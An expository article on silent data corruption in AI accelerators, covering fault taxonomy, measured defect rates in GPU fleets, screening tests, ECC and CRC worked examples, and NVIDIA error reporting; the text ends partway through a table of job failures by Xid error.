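# Fixed, non-learned error detection and reporting around AI models and accelerators

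## What can go wrong, and what a fixed check is

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest AI models train on thousands of them at once, for weeks or months, and then answer users' requests on more of the same hardware. Occasionally one of these chips returns a wrong number without reporting an error. A model can also give a false or dangerous answer even when the chips compute everything correctly.

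The hardware can compute the network wrongly, or it can compute the network correctly and the answer can still be bad. A fixed check tests for either problem using a rule that people wrote, rather than one learned from examples. The question is how much of each problem fixed checks can detect.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

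A GPU might have a flaw in one multiplier circuit. The flaw is a fault, and it stays dormant until a calculation uses a pair of numbers that triggers it. The circuit then writes a wrong product to a register, which is an error. If the program multiplies that product by zero or never reads it, the error has no further effect. If the error reaches the output, the chip has failed. The chip's failure is in turn a fault in the training job that depends on it. The job's corrupted weights are an error, and a bad answer from the finished model, perhaps months later, is the failure a user sees.

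Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault comes from a passing disturbance and leaves the hardware undamaged. *Reliable Computing I* (Tahoori, 2016) gives the example of a cosmic ray that knocks charge off a transistor and flips a bit. A permanent fault, such as a broken connection or a wire stuck at 0, remains. An intermittent fault appears, disappears and reappears. *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems* (Dubrova) gives the example of a weak solder joint. In GPUs, the cause is often a circuit path that has become slightly too slow, so it delivers the right value at one voltage or clock frequency and the wrong value at another. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) counts these faults as a type of permanent fault because the defect remains even when its effects disappear.

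Sources differ in how they use "transient" and "intermittent". In a 2025 account of its own data centres, Meta classifies overheating and other load-dependent problems as "transient", though a textbook would call most of them "intermittent".

A permanent fault can cause errors that come and go. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) showed this in simulation in *ITHICA*, a study of the defects that data-centre operators find in roughly one chip per thousand. They took an open-source processor design and forced the signal that marks an instruction's first operand as ready to stay on permanently. They then ran the same multiplication twice on the same inputs. The first multiplication started too early and used a zero in place of the operand. By the second run the operand had arrived, and the result was right. A correct result on a retest is therefore weak evidence that a suspect chip is sound.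 Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found the same pattern on real GPUs at the Chinese internet company ByteDance. Every silent error they caught traced back to a device with a lasting defect, but rerunning the same work on a bad device did not always reproduce the error.

### Four outcomes

The Open Compute Project is an industry body where Meta, Google, NVIDIA and other companies collaborate on data-centre hardware. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) describes the project's working group on silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. The project sorts the consequences of a hardware fault into four outcomes, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out as follows.

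| Outcome | The program's output | Signal from the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Correct, because the error never reached it | Usually none |
| Corrected | Correct, after a repair | A log entry, if the hardware keeps one |
| Detected but uncorrectable | Not to be trusted | An error signal |
| Silent | Wrong | None |

Crashes and hangs fit the scheme loosely, but nobody overlooks them, so in practice they belong with the detected errors. Benign and silent outcomes look the same from outside. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping training runs going through hardware problems, observes that users notice neither.

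Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, wrote in Computer Architecture Today that a chip, defective or not, should ideally give a result that is either correct or known to be wrong. A hardware check serves this goal by moving outcomes from the bottom row of the table into the rows above it. Gizopoulos also objects to the phrase "SDC detection" because a corruption is no longer silent once it is detected. The objection is fair, but the field still uses the phrase.

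The bottom row can account for a large share of faults. Tung and colleagues injected permanent faults into a simulated data-centre GPU whose memory and caches already had error-correcting codes, extra stored bits that allow some errors to be found and repaired. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, compared with 28,000 that ended in a detected error or a hang. They measured this ratio on 63 small test programs, not on a working fleet, but it shows that protecting memory leaves much of the chip uncovered.

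### What the chips do in a training step

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, with some simpler operations in between. These matrix multiplications make up most of the computation in a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots. An accelerator is essentially a chip that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at the same time.

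Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers and comes out as predictions, and a number called the loss measures how wrong they are. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. An optimizer then shifts each weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Tyagi and colleagues point out that each matrix computation in the forward pass has two counterparts in the backward pass, so a defective multiplier has about twice as many chances to corrupt the gradients as the predictions.

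Training on one chip would take far too long. In data-parallel training, many chips each hold an identical copy of the weights (or groups of chips do, when a model is too big for one). Each chip or group computes gradients on a different slice of the data. The chips then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

This averaging dilutes an error but also spreads it. If one of N chips adds an error δ to its gradient, the average moves by δ/N, and all N copies of the model receive that shift. With 10,000 chips, a modest δ has very little effect. Whether δ stays modest depends on how the chips store numbers.

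### What one flipped bit does

The older format, float32, spends 32 bits on a number: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. LLM training typically uses bfloat16, which keeps the sign and all eight exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to seven. For ordinary values, a bfloat16 number with sign bit s, exponent field E and mantissa field M stands for

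(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128).

The nearest bfloat16 number to 0.01 has the bits 0 01111000 0100100. Its exponent field E is 120 and its mantissa field M is 36, which gives 2^−7 × 1.28125, or about 0.01001. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit raises M to 37 and changes the value by about 0.6%. Flipping the top exponent bit raises E to 248 and changes the value to 2^121 × 1.28125, about 3.4 × 10^36. Averaging that value with ordinary values from 9,999 other chips still gives about 3.4 × 10^32.

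The exponent flip would do the same damage in float32, which has the same exponent field, but flipping the lowest mantissa bit would change the value by only about one part in ten million.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, as long as the result is finite, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For the top bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2^128. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that position, so a flip there makes a small gradient explode rather than shrink. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, a pattern reserved for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the marker for a meaningless result).

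Most corruption is less dramatic than the textbook case of an exploding number. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, infinities and NaNs made up 1.01% of some 600 million corrupted values. Just over half were zeros, and the rest were valid but wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of these wrong numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. A check for only infinities and NaNs would miss about 99% of the corrupted values, though a fault that corrupts many values at once may still leave a NaN among them.

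### What makes a check fixed

TrainSDC contains a clear example of a fixed check. It runs part of each layer's calculation twice, reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint (a short value computed from all the bits of the result), and raises an alarm if the fingerprints differ. No part of this rule was learned from data. By contrast, LLMFT, an earlier system discussed by Xia and colleagues, feeds features of the training run into a fault detector whose own training determined what counts as suspicious.

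Plenty of checks sit between these two because they need a threshold. TrainSDC has one of these as well. For each chip it measures how much a layer amplifies its signal, and subtracts the median of the other chips. It then compares the remainder e with recent history through the score

z = |e − μ| / s,

where μ is the median of recent remainders and s is a measure of their spread. A high enough z raises the alarm. People chose every step of this rule and data supply only a few numbers in it, so it still counts as a fixed check, though its behaviour now depends on what the recent data looked like. Xia and colleagues leave the largest deviation out of each update to the history, which helps to keep a corrupted value from widening the band that ought to catch it.

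One method on Meta's list is closer to the border between fixed and learned checks. It keeps a map of the usual outputs of every neuron, the smallest unit of a network, and flags outputs that differ from the map. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the map for a large network holds far more numbers than anyone could inspect.

The main reason to distinguish fixed checks from learned ones is that people can work out in advance what a written rule will catch. Engineers call the share of errors a check catches its coverage. Avižienis and colleagues define coverage as the probability that a technique works, given that an error of a stated class has occurred, so the figure depends on which class is stated. Running a calculation twice catches nearly every transient fault, because a passing disturbance is unlikely to spoil both runs in the same way, but a permanent defect on the same chip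 may do so. A check can therefore score close to 100% against the faults its designers assumed and do badly against the ones that occur. A trained detector might pick up patterns that no designer thought of, but its misses are harder to predict, and as a learned component it is open to the same sort of malfunction as the model it monitors.

Detecting an error is also separate from correcting or reporting it. The ByteDance system that Lei and colleagues built flags a suspicious calculation, confirms the error by comparing two executions, and reports the device. It doesn't correct the error; operators restart training from a saved copy. Correcting errors without reporting them is risky because, as Avižienis and colleagues warn, masking errors can hide a gradual loss of the redundancy used to mask them. For example, a memory chip that repairs its failing cells without reporting it looks healthy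 until an error is too large for it to repair.

### Two kinds of malfunction

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney. If a chip error caused the wrong answer, asking the same question with the same settings on a healthy chip will return Canberra. If the network's weights lead to Sydney, every healthy chip that repeats the calculation exactly will produce the same answer, bit for bit, and every hardware check will correctly pass.

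The 2004 taxonomy covers both. A service can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. An accelerator's specification is close to complete, since arithmetic determines the product of two matrices up to rounding. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a good answer from a model. The weights produced by training serve in its place. Avižienis and colleagues add that people may recognise a failure caused by an inadequate specification only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

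Fixed checks are still somewhat useful here. An engineer can specify a limit on what a learned component may do, such as a maximum speed for a vehicle, and have a monitor switch control to a simpler program when the limit is near. The monitor enforces the limit but does not check whether the component's choices within it were good.

Inside a data centre, the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper from ByteDance, reports that hardware faults in LLM training are frequently indistinguishable from software anomalies. One kind can also cause the other. Tyagi and colleagues trained small language models under simulated permanent GPU faults, and some runs finished with a normal-looking loss but lower scores on two tests of language understanding. The damage is then in the weights, so if an operator replaces the faulty GPU, the new one will compute the damaged network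 correctly and checks on its arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

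## How often accelerators miscompute, and why tests miss faulty chips

How much checking an AI system needs depends on how many of its chips are defective and how often a defective chip gives a wrong result. Data-centre operators first measured these rates on CPUs. Comparable figures for accelerators are more recent, and there are fewer of them.

### One chip in a thousand

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that some processor cores at Google passed their factory tests and then miscomputed now and then, often with no symptom except the wrong answer. They called these cores "mercurial". Engineers had long assumed that a processor that passed its tests would either compute correctly or stop in some obvious way. In the same year, Meta reported hundreds of faulty CPUs among hundreds of thousands of machines. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting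 silent data corruptions in the wild*, recall one of these CPUs, which computed 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156.24 and made rows go missing from a database.

Neither company published an exact rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million of Alibaba's CPUs over 32 months and found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. The rate varied from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 between processor designs and was no lower in newer designs than in older ones.

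Meta's 2025 account gives a higher figure, about one faulty device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips caused by cosmic rays. Meta attributes the increase to denser accelerator chips. That explanation is doubtful because Dixit and colleagues had already reported one in a thousand for CPUs in 2022. Google's figure is about the same. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, regardless of chip type. Across eleven of Google's platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and they regard these figures as lower bounds because no test finds every faulty chip.

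Mitra and colleagues also measured how often defective accelerators miscompute, by inserting checks into thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. Among accelerators already known to be defective, the median produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days).

### Counting events in training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, reports on 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributed only six of the 419 to silent data corruption. Tyagi and colleagues compare this count with Google's 2023 estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The pace is similar, since six events in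 54 days is one every nine days, but converting the Gemini estimate to a rate per chip would require knowing the number of chips.

For Llama 3 the calculation is possible. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives the exact size of the cluster as 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days that makes

16,384 × 54 × 24 ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours,

and six events in that time is about 2.8 × 10^−7 per GPU-hour. ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours give about 5.1 × 10^−7. At ByteDance's rate a single GPU would run for some 220 years between events, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would see

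5.1 × 10^−7 × 100,000 × 24 ≈ 1.2 events per day.

Both rates are lower bounds. The Llama 3 count includes only corruption that interrupted the job and that engineers then identified as corruption. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. If Meta's engineers likewise caught one corruption in six, the six events they counted imply a total of about 36. ByteDance checked more thoroughly, but it only sampled some operations and left others out, so it must have missed some errors.

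Google's fleet figures also suggest that Meta undercounted. With one defective chip in a thousand, the Llama 3 cluster would have held about 16 bad GPUs. If each erred once every 1,100 hours, they would have produced about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days, roughly three times what Meta counted. This comparison is rough because 1,100 hours is the median, some bad chips err far more often, and Meta may have removed some of its bad GPUs before training began.

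A newer run supports this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) includes a log of interruptions from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 37 of them (5.5%) classed as numerical errors or silent corruption. The log shows 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and its percentages imply a total of about 675. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the log covers about 73 days and 56 million GPU-hours. The error rate is then about 6.6 × 10^−7 per GPU-hour, though the category may include a few errors that were not silent.

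All 37 interruptions came from seven servers. An average rate per GPU-hour can predict how often a large job will be interrupted, but not how often a particular chip will fail, because nearly all chips cause no errors and a few fail repeatedly. Finding one of those few early prevents its later errors. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers took from several hours to several days to trace the cause.

### What a defective GPU writes to memory

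Real incidents are too rare to show what wrong numbers usually look like, so Tung and colleagues simulated faults in the NVIDIA study whose main counts appeared in the previous section. They used a gate-level model, which represents a GPU as logic gates and the wires between them. In each simulation they held one wire permanently at 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault) and ran one of 63 small programs that added numbers, multiplied them or multiplied matrices. They then compared the resulting memory with the memory from a fault-free run. Gate-level simulation is so slow that the whole campaign took more than three million simulator-hours, even though they first discarded faults that a program could not trigger.

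Faults in the control logic that schedules the GPU's work mostly produced zeros, which helps explain why 50.68% of the corrupted values were zeros. When such a fault stops an operation, the result never reaches memory and the output area keeps its initial zeros. In a real training job, that area might hold leftovers from an earlier operation, so the share of zeros could be quite different outside the simulator. Control faults also did the most damage, often corrupting 20–75% of one GPU core's output. A fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted fewer values, but arithmetic units take up most of the chip and so have most of the faults.

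The wrong values were also regularly spaced. A GPU handles data in groups, typically of 32 elements, and sends them through parallel paths. A defect in one path affects every element that passes through it, so errors appeared at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position, depending on the faulty unit and the number format. Lei and colleagues saw similar spacing in the output of a real defective GPU at ByteDance.

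Many training systems check for NaN and infinity because the test takes very little compute. These values made up 1.01% of the simulated corruption (0.39% NaN and 0.62% infinity), but a faulty chip may corrupt thousands of values, and one NaN among them is enough to trigger the check. ByteDance's three visible failures in 18 incidents suggest that such a check catches considerably more than 1% of incidents, though it would still miss most of them.

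Common software tools test a check by flipping one random bit in one value, which doesn't match the errors seen in the simulated GPU. Single-bit flips were under 40% of the bit-flip events there, whereas on CPUs, according to Tung and colleagues, Alibaba's data put them at 72–98%. Half of all random flips in a bfloat16 number also hit the exponent, which the simulated faults changed least often. A check that looks for unusually large values will therefore catch a larger share of random flips than of errors from a defective GPU, so tests that use random flips will overstate its coverage. Tung and colleagues propose injecting errors in the proportions they measured, including the zeros and the regular spacing.

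Their numbers depend on the stuck-at model, which leaves out the slow circuit paths behind many intermittent errors. Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a description of actual defects. Tung and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that most localised faults, whatever their physical cause, travel through the same logic to the output and leave similar traces. This is plausible for the pattern of errors, such as their spacing, but it doesn't support the model's estimates of how often errors occur. A control wire that is only sometimes late might produce fewer zeros than one stuck at a fixed value.

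The simulated chip also had only two cores, while a data-centre GPU has more than a hundred. A fault that ruins one core's output spoils half the result in the simulation but less than 1% of it on a full chip. The 63 programs were short exercises without the long chains of dependent calculations in a training step.

### Tests before a chip enters service

A chip goes through several rounds of testing before it reaches a data centre, and operators now keep testing it after it arrives. The times below combine figures from Dixit and colleagues, Mitra and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and Meta (2022).

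| Screening | When it runs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Before sale, on every chip | Minutes to a few hours |
| Integrator test | After assembly into racks | A few days to a week |
| Burn-in | On arrival at the data centre | Hours to a couple of days |
| Vendor diagnostics | On demand, with the GPU out of service | Several hours per GPU |
| Fleetscanner | During maintenance | Minutes added to each maintenance job |
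| Ripple | Alongside normal work | Less than a second per test, plus a small slowdown |
| Hardware Sentinel | Continuously, on records of software errors | No test time |

Factories use two kinds of test. In a scan test, the testing machine loads a chosen pattern of bits into the chip's internal registers, runs the circuits, and compares the new contents with the expected ones. A system-level test runs actual programs on the chip. Time is the main constraint because a factory handles millions of chips. Mitra and colleagues say manufacturers often consider tests longer than several minutes per chip impractical.

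The industry expects at most 100–500 defective chips per million to escape these tests, over the chips' lifetime. Mitra and colleagues put the real number near 5,000, counting every kind of defect, not only those that corrupt data silently. Manufacturers also learn little from the defective chips they miss. Google sends back fewer than 10% of its defective chips for detailed analysis, and for 36% of those the vendor could not reproduce any fault. Another 28% exposed gaps in the factory tests, and the vendor had closed about two thirds of those gaps. A further 29% failed tests they had once passed, so they had deteriorated since leaving the factory, and 7% were damaged on the way back.

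Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* repeats an industry belief that about 80% of silent corruption comes from chips that were already defective when they left the factory. Among the chips Google returned that had an identified cause, about half had gone bad later, which doesn't fit that belief well. But Google chose which chips to return, so its sample doesn't settle the question.

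Operators also report different results from testing before deployment. Wang and colleagues found 90% of Alibaba's faulty CPUs before the machines went into production. On one widely used Google platform, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Alibaba's total consists of CPUs that failed one set of test programs, which the company ran at three points before production, whereas Google's includes every defective machine that later tests, crash records or checks inside its own software revealed. An operator that relies on a single set of tests will conclude that they find nearly everything, because it has no other way to learn what they missed.

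Vendor diagnostics have a similar weakness. These are stress tests that the chip's maker supplies, and an operator must take the GPU out of service to run them. One suite found two of eight faulty machines that ByteDance's own checks had identified, although these machines had already passed strict screening, so their faults were hard to detect.

### Meta's three tools for machines in service

Meta's Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers on machines that are already out of service for repairs or for firmware and operating-system upgrades. In 2022 it tested each machine about once every 180 days on average, and by 2025 it was testing the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. By 2022 it had used about 4 billion seconds (127 years) of machine time.

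A chip that goes bad the day after a test can corrupt data until the next test. Meta's Ripple shortens that time by running brief tests on a machine while it does its normal work. In 2022 it ran about 2.5 billion tests a month, which took only about three machine-years. Constantly switching between tests and the workload also exposes some defects that a long, steady test misses. Because the tests can slow the workload, Meta's engineers had to measure the slowdown for each type of workload.

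Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on one family of CPU defects. Of the faulty CPUs that either tool found, Fleetscanner found 93% and Ripple 77%, with 70% found by both. Ripple found that shared 70% within 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months. These percentages don't measure coverage of all faulty CPUs, because the data exclude any that both tools missed.

Hardware Sentinel analyses software exceptions, such as crashes, instead of running tests, and looks for machines where they concentrate on one processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. Google uses a similar rule, which Mitra and colleagues give in full. It flags a core if, within 30 days, the machine's operating system kernel crashed at least five times, at least 80% of those crashes were on that core, and they occurred in at least three different places in the code. The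 last condition excludes ordinary bugs, which tend to cause crashes in the same place each time. In further testing, more than 70% of the flagged cores caused silent corruption, and fewer than 10% showed no sign of it.

Rules like these take almost no compute to run, but they only catch defects that crash programs as well as corrupt their results. A chip that only returns slightly wrong products causes no crashes, so the rules would miss it. Lei and colleagues add that such methods come from work on CPUs and do not directly suit GPU training.

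Chip makers have also begun to bring factory scan tests into the data centre, and Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA all have versions. According to Mitra and colleagues, one published design adds about 1% to a chip's area and power and reduces its performance by 3% while a test is running. It allows much longer tests than would be practical in a factory, but somebody still has to choose the right test patterns and conditions.

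### Why faulty chips pass

Tests miss faulty chips mainly because a defect may affect only certain inputs. In an example from Dixit and colleagues, a faulty chip might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but always get 3 times 4 wrong. There are 2^64 possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, so testing one multiplier on all of them at a billion pairs per second would take nearly 600 years. When Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs of a matrix multiplication that had gone wrong on a real GPU, errors appeared only in certain ranges of values. A test that uses only values outside those ranges will pass no matter how many times it runs.

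Temperature and voltage also matter, because they change how fast a circuit responds. On one of Alibaba's faulty CPUs, one test failed only above 59°C. The chip idled at about 45°C, and days of testing below the threshold found nothing. Another CPU failed one test only if a different test had run first and heated the chip. Errors on one CPU became rarer after an update to the testing software, which left the tests unchanged but ran more efficiently and produced less heat. According to Semiconductor Engineering, some defects show up at low temperatures instead, so there is no single worst temperature to test at.

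Large training jobs run chips under heavy load for weeks, and Tyagi and colleagues warn that this can activate marginal defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a paper from Amazon researchers, likewise attributes most corruption in training to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress.

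Chips also change with age. Meta's engineers ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and it gave correct results for six months before it failed.

Even with the right input at the right temperature, a faulty chip may err only occasionally. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small language model, 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already produced silent errors. Only one run went wrong. If errors arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, a test lasting t hours misses the chip with probability

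e^(−λt).

For Google's median defective accelerator, λ is about 9.2 × 10^−4 per hour in ordinary training work. The accelerator would pass an eight-hour test of similar work more than 99% of the time, and the test would have to run for about 136 days to have a 95% chance of catching it.

A test that matches a chip's defect can do far better. When Wang and colleagues reran tests on CPUs that had already failed them, just over half of the CPU-test pairs produced errors more than once a minute. But nobody knows beforehand which test will expose a given chip's defect. In one group of tens of thousands of Alibaba CPUs, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues suggest giving more time to tests that have found faults before, which makes sense for familiar defects but does little to find new ones.

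Mitra and colleagues conclude more generally that, because defective chips err repeatedly, an operator can eventually detect them by checking a sample of their real work, with the inputs and temperatures that actually occur. Some of a chip's wrong results will get through before the operator detects it.

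## Error-correcting codes in memory and links, and the reports hardware sends

Hardware can protect memory and links more directly than screening does, by checking every piece of data each time a chip reads or receives it. These checks use codes, which are extra bits computed from the data by a fixed rule.

### From one parity bit to eight check bits

The simplest code is a parity bit. To store the four bits 1011, a memory adds a fifth bit that makes the number of ones even, here a 1. If one of the five bits flips, the number of ones becomes odd, and the memory detects the error at the next read. Parity doesn't show which bit flipped, so the memory can't repair the error, and it misses two flips because they leave the number of ones even. According to NVIDIA (2023), some of the on-chip memory in its GPUs has only parity, so even a single flip there counts as uncorrectable.

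In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a way to locate the flipped bit using several overlapping parity bits. The smallest useful version stores four data bits in seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Each parity bit keeps the number of ones even within its own group:

- group 1 is positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- group 2 is positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
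- group 4 is positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To store 1011, the code puts its four bits, in order, into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The data bits in group 1 contain two ones, so its parity bit is 0. Group 2 has three, so its parity bit is 1, and group 4 has two, so its parity bit is 0. The full word is 0110011.

Suppose the bit in position 6 flips, so the memory now holds 0110001. The hardware recounts the ones in each group and finds that group 1 still has an even number, but groups 2 and 4 have odd numbers. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit, so the hardware flips that bit back. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups. A flipped parity bit makes only its own group fail, so the code can repair parity bits too.

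With r parity bits, the checks can produce 2^r patterns of passes and failures. One pattern means "no error", so the code can distinguish 2^r − 1 positions. Servers commonly protect 64 data bits at a time. Six parity bits are too few for this because they can distinguish only 63 positions. Seven can distinguish 127, which covers all 71 bits (64 data and 7 parity).

This code still fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both flip in the small example, groups 1 and 2 fail, which points to position 3, and the hardware changes that bit even though it was correct. Servers therefore add an eighth check bit, a parity bit over the whole word. One flip makes the overall parity odd. Two flips leave it even but make at least one group fail, and the hardware then reports an uncorrectable error instead of attempting a repair. Engineers call this 72-bit arrangement SECDED, for "single error correction,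 double error detection". *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes the memory and caches of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs as having SECDED protection.

Three flips make the overall parity odd, just as one does, so the hardware may treat them as a single flip. It then reports a successful repair and passes on a wrong number. With the layout above extended to 72 bits, this happens for 45,304 of the 59,640 sets of three bits, or 76%. In the other 24%, the failed groups point to a position that does not exist, which exposes the error. Better layouts lower the 76% but can't bring it to zero. Four flips are less dangerous than three. They leave the overall parity even, so the hardware attempts no repair, and it misses only the roughly 1% of four-bit combinations that also pass all seven group checks.

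These percentages are based on bit flips at random positions, but one physical fault in a memory often flips several neighbouring bits. ECC can also miss errors. ByteDance's engineers found a flipped memory bit that ECC had not reported.

### Why links resend instead of repairing

When data travels between chips, the sender still has the original, so the receiver only has to detect an error and ask for the data again. Links usually detect errors with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as one binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor, and sends the remainder along with the message. The division replaces subtraction with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

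Take the message 1101 and the divisor 1011. The sender appends three zeros, then repeatedly lines up the divisor with the leftmost 1 and applies exclusive-or:

1101000 → 0110000 → 0011100 → 0001010 → 0000001.

The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides what arrives by the same divisor, and an intact message leaves a remainder of zero. If noise flips the third and fourth bits, the receiver gets 1110001, finds a remainder of 101, and requests the data again.

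A well-chosen CRC with an r-bit remainder catches any burst of errors up to r bits long and misses about one in 2^r longer random bursts, or about one in four billion for a 32-bit remainder. NVLink, the connection between NVIDIA GPUs in the same server, checks data with CRCs and, according to Cui and colleagues, resends from the last good packet after a mismatch. A CRC detects only errors that occur in transit, so a GPU that has computed a wrong gradient will still send it with a valid CRC.

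### What happens after an error in GPU memory

When ECC repairs a single flipped bit, the program gets the right data and continues. AMD's hardware logs these repairs, according to the company's *Reliability, availability, serviceability (RAS)*. Cui and colleagues write that an isolated repair on the A100 or H100 leaves no entry in the error log, but that the driver (the software that operates the GPU) treats repeated flips at the same address as an uncorrectable error. This rule partly addresses the risk that unlogged repairs will hide a failing memory cell.

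An uncorrectable error sets off three steps. The first is containment, in which the driver ends the application that encountered the bad data so that the data can't spread. Before Ampere, the A100's generation, such an error affected everything running on the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*, other programs on Ampere and later data-centre GPUs continue unaffected unless containment fails, which is rare.

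Next, the driver marks the affected page, a block of memory it allocates as a unit, as unusable. The GPU can then accept new work without a reset, as NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* explains. The last step, row remapping, happens at the next reset. Memory chips have banks made up of rows of cells, and each bank includes some spare rows. The hardware permanently replaces the bad row with a spare, and the page returns to use.

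The number of repairs is limited. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which governs the return of faulty GPUs, lists three events that count as a remapping failure:

- an uncorrectable error in a bank where eight rows have already had such errors and been replaced;
- an uncorrectable error in a row that the GPU has already remapped;
- 512 remappings for uncorrectable errors across the whole GPU.

A GPU with such a failure qualifies for replacement once NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms it. Some GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation can also try to replace a whole memory channel with a spare. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, they do this when a bank in the channel has already had two remappings and then has another uncorrectable error. The replacement takes effect after a reboot.

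For the on-chip cache, the replacement limit is more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in an address bank with only parity, or more than two in a bank with SECDED. NVIDIA (2023) explains that background radiation causes occasional uncorrectable errors in parity-protected memory, so a single error is not evidence of a defect. The limits therefore rely on repeated errors in one place to distinguish permanent faults from temporary disturbances. These checks are fixed, but NVIDIA has revised their thresholds since its 2023 rule, which set a single limit of four for all on-chip memory.

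### How the error reaches an operator

CPUs report hardware errors through machine-check records. The processor uses sets of registers to record the type of error, often the address, and whether it corrected the error. The operating system copies these records to a log, and a serious uncorrected error also interrupts the running program. AMD names CPER (Common Platform Error Record) as the standard format for reporting such events.

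NVIDIA's driver writes numbered messages called Xid errors to the operating system's log. A contained memory error might begin "Xid (PCI:0000:01:00): 94, pid=7062, Contained". The first part gives the GPU's address on the server's PCI bus, 94 is the error type, and 7062 is the process ID of the program that encountered the error. NVIDIA warns that an Xid message can indicate a hardware fault, a bug in NVIDIA's software or a bug in the user's program.

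An operator therefore needs more than the Xid number. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* lists rules for combinations of messages, to be tried in order of priority. The first rule that fits gives an action, such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support. Software can follow many of these rules automatically. For example, Meta's cluster tools include *row_remap*, a health check for pending or failed remappings.

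### Which reported errors end jobs

Cui and colleagues studied these reports on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Their logs cover 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, for a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. They merged identical messages from the same GPU that arrived within five seconds of each other. If a job failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error, they attributed the failure to that error.

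| Reported error (Xid number) | A100 events | H100 events | A100 jobs that failed, of those affected | H100 jobs that failed, of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit (31) | 8,863 | 1,737 | 3,206 of 3,543 | 93 of 126 |
| GPU's control processor (119, 120) | 3,857 | 3 | 31 of 31 | No jobs affected |
| NVLink (74) | 1,922 | 0 | 43 of 80 | No jobs affected |
| Link to power management (122, 123) | 77 | 0 | 40 of 41 | No jobs affected |
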